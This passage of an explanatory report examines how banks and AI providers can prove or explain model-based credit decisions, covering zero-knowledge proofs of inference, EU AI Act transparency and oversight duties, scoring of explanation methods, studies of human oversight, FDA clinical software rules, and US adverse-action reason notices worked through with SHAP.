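*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports how long such proofs take for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving the operations it covers took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. Large training runs use trillions of tokens, so a challenge this small can only be a spot check.

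### Proving what a hidden model computed

Using cryptography to hold automated decisions to account goes back at least to *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) by Joshua Kroll and colleagues. They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They aimed for "procedural regularity", which includes fixing the rules in advance and applying the same ones to everybody. A decision-maker would first publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule, and later give each person a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produced their result.

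The loan formula is simple enough to illustrate this by hand. It contains five secret numbers: 600, 1, −1, 5 and −10.

1. Before anyone applies, the bank pairs these with the random numbers 15, 5, 9, 4 and 20. For each pair it calculates 3 × the secret number + 7 × the random number and publishes the last three digits: 905, 38, 60, 43 and 110.
2. The applicant combines the published values using the inputs 40, 80, 2 and 3: 905 + 40 × 38 + 80 × 60 + 2 × 43 + 3 × 110 = 7641, which becomes 641.
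3. The bank combines its random numbers in the same way, giving 15 + 200 + 720 + 8 + 60 = 1003. It sends the applicant this number and the score of 540.
4. The applicant calculates 3 × 540 + 7 × 1003 = 8641. The last three digits are again 641, so the score passes.

If the bank had secretly deducted 12 points per enquiry, the score would have been 534 and the last step would have given 623. The toy version is easy to cheat, since a score of 547 with the number 1000 also gives 641. Real schemes use calculations where nobody should be able to find a second pair that gives the same result. A full zero-knowledge proof would also keep the 1003 hidden.

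The proof shows only that the model fixed by the commitment gives 540 for the inputs 40, 80, 2 and 3. But five applicants with suitably different inputs could compare their scores and solve five equations for the five secret numbers, so no proof system can keep a formula this simple secret for long.

### What these proofs cost for large models

Neural networks also contain steps that are not simple sums, and these require far more computation to prove. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the 2024 zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days.

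The estimate looks much too high because it multiplies the 803 seconds by 2,000, when the per-token rate that *Sable* (2026) gives for zkLLM implies that they already cover about 2,000 tokens. One pass can check the whole answer once it has been generated.

Proving times have since fallen sharply. *Sable* compares systems by proving time per parameter and token. The table converts its figures for Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve into seconds. The figures come from different hardware, and the systems prove slightly different things.

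| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 10 seconds for 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | Intended, but the mathematical argument is incomplete for this version |

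Ten seconds of proving on a GPU rented for a few dollars an hour costs about a cent, not counting the one-off setup. However, Song reports that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the time an eight-GPU server needs to process the prompt. A bank might accept that overhead for every disputed refusal, but probably not for every chatbot message.

Song's more basic objection to FlashProve is that it proves a calculation with whole numbers, while companies run their models with rounded decimals. The two calculations can diverge on long texts, and then an honest company cannot prove its real answer. FlashProve-Next instead commits to the calculation that actually ran and checks random samples of it, allowing for rounding. Checking an eight-megabyte proof takes about ten milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

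Sampling weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Reducing this tolerance to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song also accepts that some tricks designed to fool the checks would work. The default settings are good enough to catch a company that sends some customers to a much cheaper model, but too loose for a loan decision that depends on a single number in the output.

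A method that needs much less computation shows the checker only a small part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested such a method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But the proof reveals some of the model's internal values and the corresponding weights, and the checker doesn't see the other internal values.

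Proofs can cover explanations as well as outputs. In *ExpProof* (2025), Yadav and colleagues adapted the explanation method LIME so that a bank could prove it had run the method correctly on a hidden model. The proof shows that this version of LIME, run on the committed model, gives this explanation for this applicant. In their tests on small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

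This proof stops a bank from inventing an explanation or running LIME on a more defensible model than the one that made the decision. But a correctly calculated explanation can still be misleading if LIME's simple formula fits the model poorly for cases close to this applicant's.

### Does a correct calculation mean a correct decision?

A bank that can prove its calculation may argue that the applicant has nothing left to dispute. It could say the refusal was right because it fixed the model before the applicant applied, and the model gave a score of 540 when the pass mark was 620.

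The argument fails first because the inputs may be wrong. In the earlier case of the unreported card payment, the bank can prove that its model gives 540 for utilisation of 80 percent and 620 for utilisation of 0. Both proofs are valid, but neither is evidence of what the applicant owed. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

The credit agency could sign the figures it supplies, and the bank could include that signature in the proof to show that the 80 came from the agency. The agency may have signed a mistake, but the applicant would at least know to complain to the agency.

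The rule may also be unlawful. If the formula deducted 100 points from members of an ethnic minority, the bank could still commit to it in advance, apply it to everyone and produce a valid proof for each refusal. Kroll and colleagues recognised that procedural regularity does not guarantee fairness and treated discrimination as a separate problem.

A bank can prove some further facts about a hidden formula, such as that ethnicity is not an input. But whether the bank has a good enough reason to use years of credit history is a legal judgement that no one can derive from the weights.

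Finally, the proof covers only what the bank put into the committed program. If the pass mark is in a separate policy document, or a clerk can override the score, the bank has proved that the program produced a score of 540, but not that the refusal followed from that score.

The bank's argument has some force. If the applicant suspects that the bank used a harsher model for certain customers or made up the score afterwards, a valid proof is a good answer, and the dispute can then focus on the facts and the rule. A proof can also help the applicant. After seeing the card statement, the bank could prove, without disclosing the formula, that its committed model gives 620 for the corrected figure. This would give the applicant the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, without requiring trust in the bank's answer.

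### Which duties the proofs fit

Zero-knowledge proofs are well suited to showing that a bank used the same model for everyone. This works only if all applicants see the same cryptographic commitment to the model, so the bank has to publish it somewhere it can't secretly show people different versions. The AI Act doesn't require such a proof. The closest demand is in the draft logging standard, which includes a check that a system matched the version placed on the market. A signed model and an attested server may be enough for that check.

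Commitments and signatures also prevent later substitution. For example, a hash held outside the software company since 2028 would show that the formula in the company's technical documentation is still the original.

Proofs are also useful when a company refuses to disclose a model because it is a trade secret, a conflict that has reached the EU's highest court. Market surveillance authorities need proofs less because they can already inspect documentation in confidence. The applicant cannot, but could use a proof to check that the formula gave 540 without seeing it.

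Commitments are a poor fit for Article 10, because a company can commit to a data set full of errors, and judging whether past borrowers represent future applicants requires statistics and knowledge of the market. Article 53 calls for a summary that people can read. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model was trained on its articles needs to see its domain name on a list, which a hash does not provide. A commitment could at most stop the provider from changing the underlying data set later.

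Signed metadata and watermarks are the intended tools for Article 50(2). They can show the applicant that a machine probably wrote the refusal letter, but not whether the reasons in it are true. Zero-knowledge proofs don't satisfy the duties to give reasons or review a decision either. The applicant may be able to verify the score of 540 in ten milliseconds without learning that the card balance lowered it by 80 points, or whom to ask for a correction.

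## Explaining a system to the organisation that uses it

Articles 11, 13 and 14 of the AI Act require the software company to explain its scoring system to the authorities and to the bank before anyone applies for a loan. These duties apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

| Provision | Audience | What the company supplies for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities | The formula, the reasons for its design, and test results |
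| Article 13 | The bank | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, inputs and the meaning of a score |
| Article 14 | The bank's staff who oversee the system | Tools that let them understand, question and override a score |

The company must write the technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system optimises for. The company would therefore have to explain why it chose to count recent enquiries. That explanation is close to the justification that applicants rarely get, but they have no right to read it. Providers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own compliance, so an authority may not read the documentation until something goes wrong.

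According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data, such as the unit for card utilisation.

Developers can already provide much of this information in a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card for the scoring system could state that it suits consumer loans but not business loans, and that it is less accurate for people under 25, though the card would not explain why this applicant scored 540.

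Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The staff responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The people who read the instructions may not be the ones who see the scores. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found that front-desk staff in banks take loan applications and pass some of them to risk analysts. It also found that credit checks often use a traffic-light system. A clerk who sees only a red light can't tell that the card balance caused it, even if head office has a good manual.

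### Does the Act require explainable models?

Article 13(3)(b)(iv) is the Act's most direct reference to explaining outputs. It requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". A company that sells a neural network with no such capabilities could argue that the requirement doesn't apply. Under Article 14, staff should be able to interpret the output, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", but the article doesn't require any to be available.

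Some writers nevertheless read a strong duty into these articles. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) states that, since August 2026, high-risk systems have had to explain individual decisions on demand to regulators or affected people. The date is wrong because of the postponement, and Article 13 concerns information for deployers. The paper's case study is a fraud detection system, which the Act exempts from its credit-scoring category.

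Panigutti and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the draft AI Act neither required explainability methods nor banned black boxes. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, which helps coordinators decide whom to move when beds run out. They found that explainable AI (XAI) can help a company meet its transparency and oversight duties but can't fulfil all of its obligations. Like Dhaini and colleagues, they found no concrete technical requirements in the Act. They also found that it mostly regulates providers and deployers and neglects the needs of the clinicians who use the predictions.

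The best argument for a stronger duty is Article 13(1), which lacks the qualifier "where applicable". It requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. But interpreting an output can require less than explaining it. Suppose the company replaces the formula with a neural network. It tells the bank that 30 percent of past borrowers with scores near 540 missed payments, and that scores are unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history. The bank knows what 540 means and when to distrust it, but not why this applicant received it.

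That might be enough for Article 13, but it does less to satisfy Article 14. A clerk who doesn't know that the score depended mainly on the card balance is unlikely to notice when an outdated balance has produced a bad score. The most defensible reading is that the Act requires staff to be able to interpret and correct the system, but lets the company choose how to achieve this. For some systems, the only practical way will be to use an explainable model or an explanation tool.

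The bank also has reason to want explanations because it may owe the applicant one under Article 86. But Article 13(1) ties the necessary degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, which do not include the one in Article 86. A bank that needs its supplier's help to explain refusals would be wise to require that help in the contract.

The Commission could settle some of these questions in its guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements in practice. It planned to develop them during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The draft European standard on logging also covers transparency and human oversight.

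### Scoring ten methods against the Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to find a way to calculate which explanation tool a company should choose. They started with over 100 methods from 30 surveys and kept ten that at least ten surveys cited. All ten can explain a model without access to its internal workings.

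They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, in three groups:

- Faithfulness: the explanation names only inputs that influenced the output (no false positives), leaves out only inputs that didn't (no false negatives), and covers the model's whole rationale (completeness).
- Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations (stability), and the explanation is hard to manipulate (adversarial robustness).
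- Complexity: the explanation is short (sparsity) or fine-grained (level of detail).

A lawyer on the team then judged which properties each provision requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For Article 86, the lawyer treated stability, sparsity and both kinds of error as mandatory, and adversarial robustness as partly required. Article 11 requires every property except sparsity, because an authority can read a long document.

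A filter removes methods whose scope or stage doesn't fit the legal requirement before any are scored. Article 11 calls for an account of the whole model before use, so the filter removes methods that only explain single outputs. Article 86 calls for an account of one decision after it is made, which excludes a chart of the model's average behaviour.

The SHAP calculation under Article 86 shows how the scoring works. SHAP gives each input a share of the score, with a formula that US lenders also use when stating reasons.

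1. It has 5 for both kinds of error. The average is 5, and dividing by the maximum of 5 gives 1.0 for faithfulness.
2. It has 4 for stability and 4 for adversarial robustness. The weighted average is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 4, which gives 0.8 for robustness.
3. It has 3 for sparsity, which gives 0.6 for complexity.
4. The average of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.80.

Sovrano and colleagues published the top three totals for each provision. The table adds the others, calculated from their ratings and formula.

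| Method | What it would produce for the loan | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share of the score for each input | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Anchors | A short rule under which the refusal almost always stands | 0.68 | 0.53 | Excluded |
| RuleSHAP | Rules that imitate the model, chosen with help from SHAP | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| CEM | Facts sufficient for the refusal, and missing facts that would have changed it | 0.67 | 0.64 | Excluded |
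| DiCE | Several sets of changes that would lead to approval | 0.67 | 0.61 | Excluded |
| ICE | A curve of this applicant's score as one input varies | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| RuleFit | Rules and a linear formula that imitate the model | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Decision tree | A chart of yes-or-no questions that imitates the model | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| LIME | A simple formula fitted around this applicant | 0.40 | 0.30 | Excluded |
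| Partial dependence plot | The average curve for one input across all applicants | Excluded | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The two decimal places suggest more precision than the method has. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the three authors then checked them against the literature and changed every one. The ratings compare the ten methods with each other, and nobody tested them on a credit model or asked a regulator whether they reflect compliance. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores are not proof of compliance.

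Small changes in the ratings can also change the rankings. The rankings held when the legal weights were varied by up to 0.2, but that test did not vary the ratings. If Anchors were rated 2 instead of 3 for false negatives, it would fall from second place to fifth under Article 86.

Averaging the ratings is a more serious problem, because a good rating on one property can offset a bad one on a mandatory property. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which the same paper treats as mandatory. Two runs for the same applicant could produce different rules, and the brevity of those rules wouldn't make up for that in court. If a method needed a rating of at least 3 on every mandatory property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass.

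The scale also inflates the scores of weak methods. Because it divides by 5, a method rated worst on everything would still score 0.20. If the worst rating counted as zero, LIME's score under Article 86 would fall from 0.40 to 0.25, though the order of the methods would stay the same.

The legal half of the calculation is also open to dispute. Article 86 calls for "clear and meaningful explanations" and doesn't mention stability or false negatives, so a court could weigh these properties differently or ignore them. The comparison also leaves out models that people can interpret directly, such as the loan formula. The company could print that four-input formula, which would probably explain it better than any of the ten methods. The comparison's scores are most useful for shortlisting methods when a model is too complicated to explain this way.

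### Do explanations improve oversight?

Even a faithful explanation helps oversight only if staff make better decisions after seeing it. The main worry is over-reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting a system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to it. In the loan example, over-reliance would mean a clerk confirming a refusal based on an outdated card balance.

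The broadest evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks. People with both AI advice and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people with only the advice by 0.09. If performance follows a bell curve, this smaller gain means that the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54 percent of those with only the advice, compared with 50 percent if the explanation had no effect.

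Even that small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Feature attributions, which include SHAP, had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

Average performance is also an imperfect measure of oversight. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and staff who see no explanations accept every recommendation. With explanations, they reject 10 of the 20 mistakes but also 10 good recommendations. They still get 80 cases right, although they now catch half the errors. The opposite change could also leave the average the same, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that explanations have no influence. According to Cau (2025), the evidence on whether feature-based explanations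 reduce over-reliance is inconclusive.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is closer to the refused loan. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game about repaying money or done a timed addition task, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

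One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, calculated with LIME. In one example from the generic AI, a man got two plus signs for his gender and a woman got two minus signs. The researchers had warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

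The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the preference for Germans. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

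Participants did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The experiment does not show that explanations are useless, because everyone who had AI advice also saw the grades. It does show that staff can see evidence of discrimination and still let the discrimination affect their choices. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which the bank can provide but an explanation tool cannot.

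Explanations seem to help more when they are easy to check. In five experiments with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance fell when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. In the loan example, a clerk who sees "card utilisation 80 percent: −80 points" can compare the figure with a recent card statement in a minute. The clerk could not check a list of 300 attributions from a neural network as quickly.

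Organisations can also make staff think before they see the system's answer. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs such as asking people for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations alone did, but participants liked them least. A bank could ask its clerks to check the four inputs before the score appears, which would take longer but might catch more mistakes.

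### The American rule on clinical software

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that its maker intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that does not meet all four criteria remains a device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

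The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how a maker can meet this criterion. The software or its labelling should state the intended users and patients, the inputs, and the quality requirements for those inputs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, on what data, and with what results. The output should show anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary.

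One example in the guidance is a program that suggests follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease, based on the patient's age and average daily steps. It shows how the patient compares with similar patients and warns if the step count is missing for some days. For the loan, an equivalent warning would be that the card company hasn't reported a balance for two months.

None of this requires an explainable model in the technical sense. The FDA says that professionals benefit from seeing how the logic applied to a particular patient, but most of its list concerns documentation and context, much like Article 13. The FDA is stricter than Article 13 about time, and software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours therefore remains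 a device, however well its output is explained. According to an article in the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance also made the level of automation relevant to this criterion.

The EU treats human review differently. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a bank can't take its scoring system out of that class by having a clerk check every refusal. The European approach seems safer given the evidence on oversight, because the American exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing, so a maker can qualify for it without showing that professionals who read the explanations catch more bad advice.

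## Stating the reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

Even if a bank's staff understand its scoring system well, a refused applicant knows only what the bank chooses or has to disclose. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make American lenders give reasons for refusing credit. The detailed rules that followed work very well for a points table like the one in the test case, but lenders now have to apply them to models that don't award points for each fact.

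### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains Regulation B and its official commentary. *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Notice of a refusal must be in writing and must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the notice doesn't state the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the notice and the reasons orally.

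The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. If the bank wrote only "Your score was 540 and our pass mark is 620", the letter would break the rule even though it was true.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds more detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
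- The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of a car.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, they must come from both stages.

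The bank doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so its letter would only need to say "card utilisation" and could leave out the recorded figure of 80 percent. An applicant who had paid off the card would then have to guess that the bank's figure was out of date.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate disclosure. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, anyone who refuses credit partly or wholly because of information in a consumer report must notify the consumer and disclose the credit score they used. They must also disclose up to four "key factors", or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition of key factors as the elements that lowered the person's score, listed in order of importance.

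The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a bank combines a credit agency's score with the applicant's income and refuses the loan mainly because the income is too low. The top key factor in the score might be a short credit history, but the principal reason for the refusal would be income. According to the commentary, disclosing the key factors therefore doesn't satisfy the duty to give principal reasons.

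### Does the guidance on complex algorithms still stand?

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concludes that lenders must give the reasons for a refusal whatever technology they use, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence, and it may not use a model if it can't give accurate reasons for that model's refusals.

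The 2023 circular dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on a standard form. The CFPB said that if a lender uses an algorithm and refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future income. Likewise, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of where someone shops would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

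The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew together, and according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, none of these had the force of law. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) attributed the decision to a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' reasoning.

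The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which advises consumers' lawyers, argues that the law is unchanged and that courts can still find the old guidance persuasive. The NCLC has an interest in that conclusion, but the regulation supports its argument on the main points. The text has no exception for complex models. The commentary, which is still in place, requires creditors to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" and warns against ticking the closest factor on a form.

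Lenders have lost some useful detail from the 2022 circular, though. In a note on post-hoc explanations, the CFPB warned that these only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them. A separate method calculates such explanations after the model has produced its output. No other part of the rules names these methods, so a lender now has to infer the need for validation from the word "accurately".

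The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments removed liability for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists section 1002.9, which governs notices, among the provisions left unchanged. A pending lawsuit seeks to overturn the amendments, but the duty to give reasons should stay the same whoever wins.

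The OCC's framework for examiners calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged but acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain. The framework creates no enforceable standards.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework doesn't address AI models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Regulation B already gives consumers most of this. The group's other proposal, independent audits of lending models, would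 do more to show whether the reasons lenders give are true.

### How the Shapley value divides up a score

Many lenders with machine learning models use SHAP to choose which reasons to state. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP applies the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Shah used the same averaging over orders to divide responsibility between an agent's mistakes.

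For a credit score, the "members" are the inputs. The calculation starts with a baseline, which can be one reference applicant or a whole population. It replaces the baseline values with the real applicant's values one at a time and records how the score changes. The change from each input can depend on which values have already been replaced, so the calculation averages that change over every possible order.

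Let n be the number of inputs, S a set of inputs that already have the applicant's values, and v(S) the average score with those values in place and the rest taken from the baseline. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in score when input i gets its real value. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With four inputs, this share is 1/4 if S is empty or contains all three others, and 1/12 if it contains one or two of them.

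The Shapley value is the only rule for assigning contributions to inputs that has all four of the following properties. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Two inputs that always have the same effect get equal contributions, and an input that never changes the score gets zero. If a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models.

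In a linear formula such as the bank's, the order makes no difference. Changing utilisation from 40 to 80 percent lowers the score by 40 points whatever the applicant's income or history, so the average over all orders is also −40. The whole calculation reduces to

φᵢ = weight × (value − baseline)

The order in which inputs are changed matters if they interact. Suppose the bank deducted a further 30 points from anyone with utilisation above 70 percent and less than three years of history. If we start with someone who has 40 percent utilisation and eight years of history, and switch to the applicant's values one at a time, the deduction applies only once both have changed. Utilisation changes second in half of the orders and history in the other half, so each gets −15. This even split follows from the rule's symmetry and isn't evidence of which of the two the bank's experts cared about.

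### One refusal with two different first reasons

The official commentary suggests two methods for choosing the principal reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

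For a linear formula, both suggestions are Shapley calculations. An applicant's points for a factor are the factor's weight times the applicant's value, and the average points are the weight times the average value. The difference is weight × (value − baseline), where the baseline is the average value.

Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 thousand, utilisation of 40 percent, eight years of history and one recent enquiry, which gives a score of 640. Applicants who just reached the pass mark have an average income of 45 thousand, utilisation of 65 percent, ten years of history and one recent enquiry, which gives 620. The refused applicant's score of 540 breaks down as follows.

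| Input | Applicant | All applicants | Contribution | Just passed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 80 percent | 40 percent | −40 | 65 percent | −15 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 8 years | −30 | 10 years | −40 |
| Recent enquiries | 3 | 1 | −20 | 1 | −20 |
| Income | 40 thousand | 50 thousand | −10 | 45 thousand | −5 |
| Total | 540 | 640 | −100 | 620 | −80 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the main reason for the refusal is card utilisation. With the same model, a comparison with only those who just passed makes length of credit history the main reason and moves utilisation to third place. People who just passed also tended to have high card balances, but they made up for them with long credit histories, so the applicant's 80 percent utilisation stands out less among them.

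Both answers are correct, and the commentary allows both methods. The comparison with people who just passed more directly explains why the bank refused this applicant, because its contributions add up to exactly the 80 points the applicant was short. The comparison with everyone gives a first reason that the applicant can do more about, since the applicant can't quickly acquire eight years of history.

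The choice of baseline could also determine whether anyone discovers a mistake. Suppose the bank gives two reasons, the 80 percent utilisation figure is outdated, and correcting it would bring the applicant up to the pass mark. If the baseline is all applicants, the letter lists utilisation and history, so the applicant knows to check the card balance. If the baseline is applicants who just passed, the letter lists history and enquiries and omits utilisation, so it doesn't point the applicant to the error.

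If the bank listed all four inputs, it would mostly solve the problem under Regulation B, though it is doubtful that five points for income is a principal reason. The problem would remain under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if the 540 counts as a credit score under that act, which is less certain for a score that includes income. The bank would then have to list the key factors in order of importance, and that order depends on the baseline.

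Some intuitive baselines fail the commentary's test. The bank in the earlier examples gave card utilisation and recent enquiries as its reasons because only those two inputs took points off the starting 600. This method compares the applicant with someone who has zero for everything, including income. History contributes +10 in that comparison, so it would not appear in the letter, although it ranks first or second by both of the commentary's methods. An American bank that chose reasons this way would be taking a legal risk even if its formula were completely transparent.

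### Does an attribution satisfy the duty?

A lender with a complicated model might defend its use of SHAP like this:

1. The law requires the factors that contributed most to the refusal.
2. SHAP measures how much each input contributed to the score.
3. The inputs with the largest negative contributions are therefore the principal reasons.
4. The lender can translate those inputs into words that describe them accurately.
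5. A letter based on SHAP therefore satisfies the law.

For the loan formula, this is a good argument, because SHAP gives the same result as the commentary's own methods. But a neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender has nothing to compare with an average until SHAP has divided up the score. The lender then has to show that the division describes what the model did.

#### Correlated inputs

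SHAP must fill in the inputs that haven't yet received the applicant's values. One version draws them from the whole baseline population, whatever values are already in place. Another draws them only from people who resemble the applicant in those values. The versions differ when inputs are correlated, as age and length of credit history are.

Suppose the applicant is 22, and people of that age have three years of credit history on average. The bank's formula doesn't use age. History is worth 40 points to the average applicant, 15 to the average 22-year-old and 10 to this applicant. In the version that looks for similar people, adding age first lowers the expected points from 40 to 15, and then adding history lowers them to 10. In the opposite order, history accounts for the whole drop from 40 to 10, and age changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, age contributes −12.5 points and history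 −17.5.

A letter based on this result could give age as a reason even though the formula never used it, and the commentary allows only factors that the system actually scored. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Hugh Chen and colleagues, 2020) recommends the version that ignores correlations for explaining a model. That version assigns zero to age and −30 to history, which suits Regulation B better, but it also tests the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A linear formula handles these sensibly, but a neural network's output for them may be close to arbitrary.

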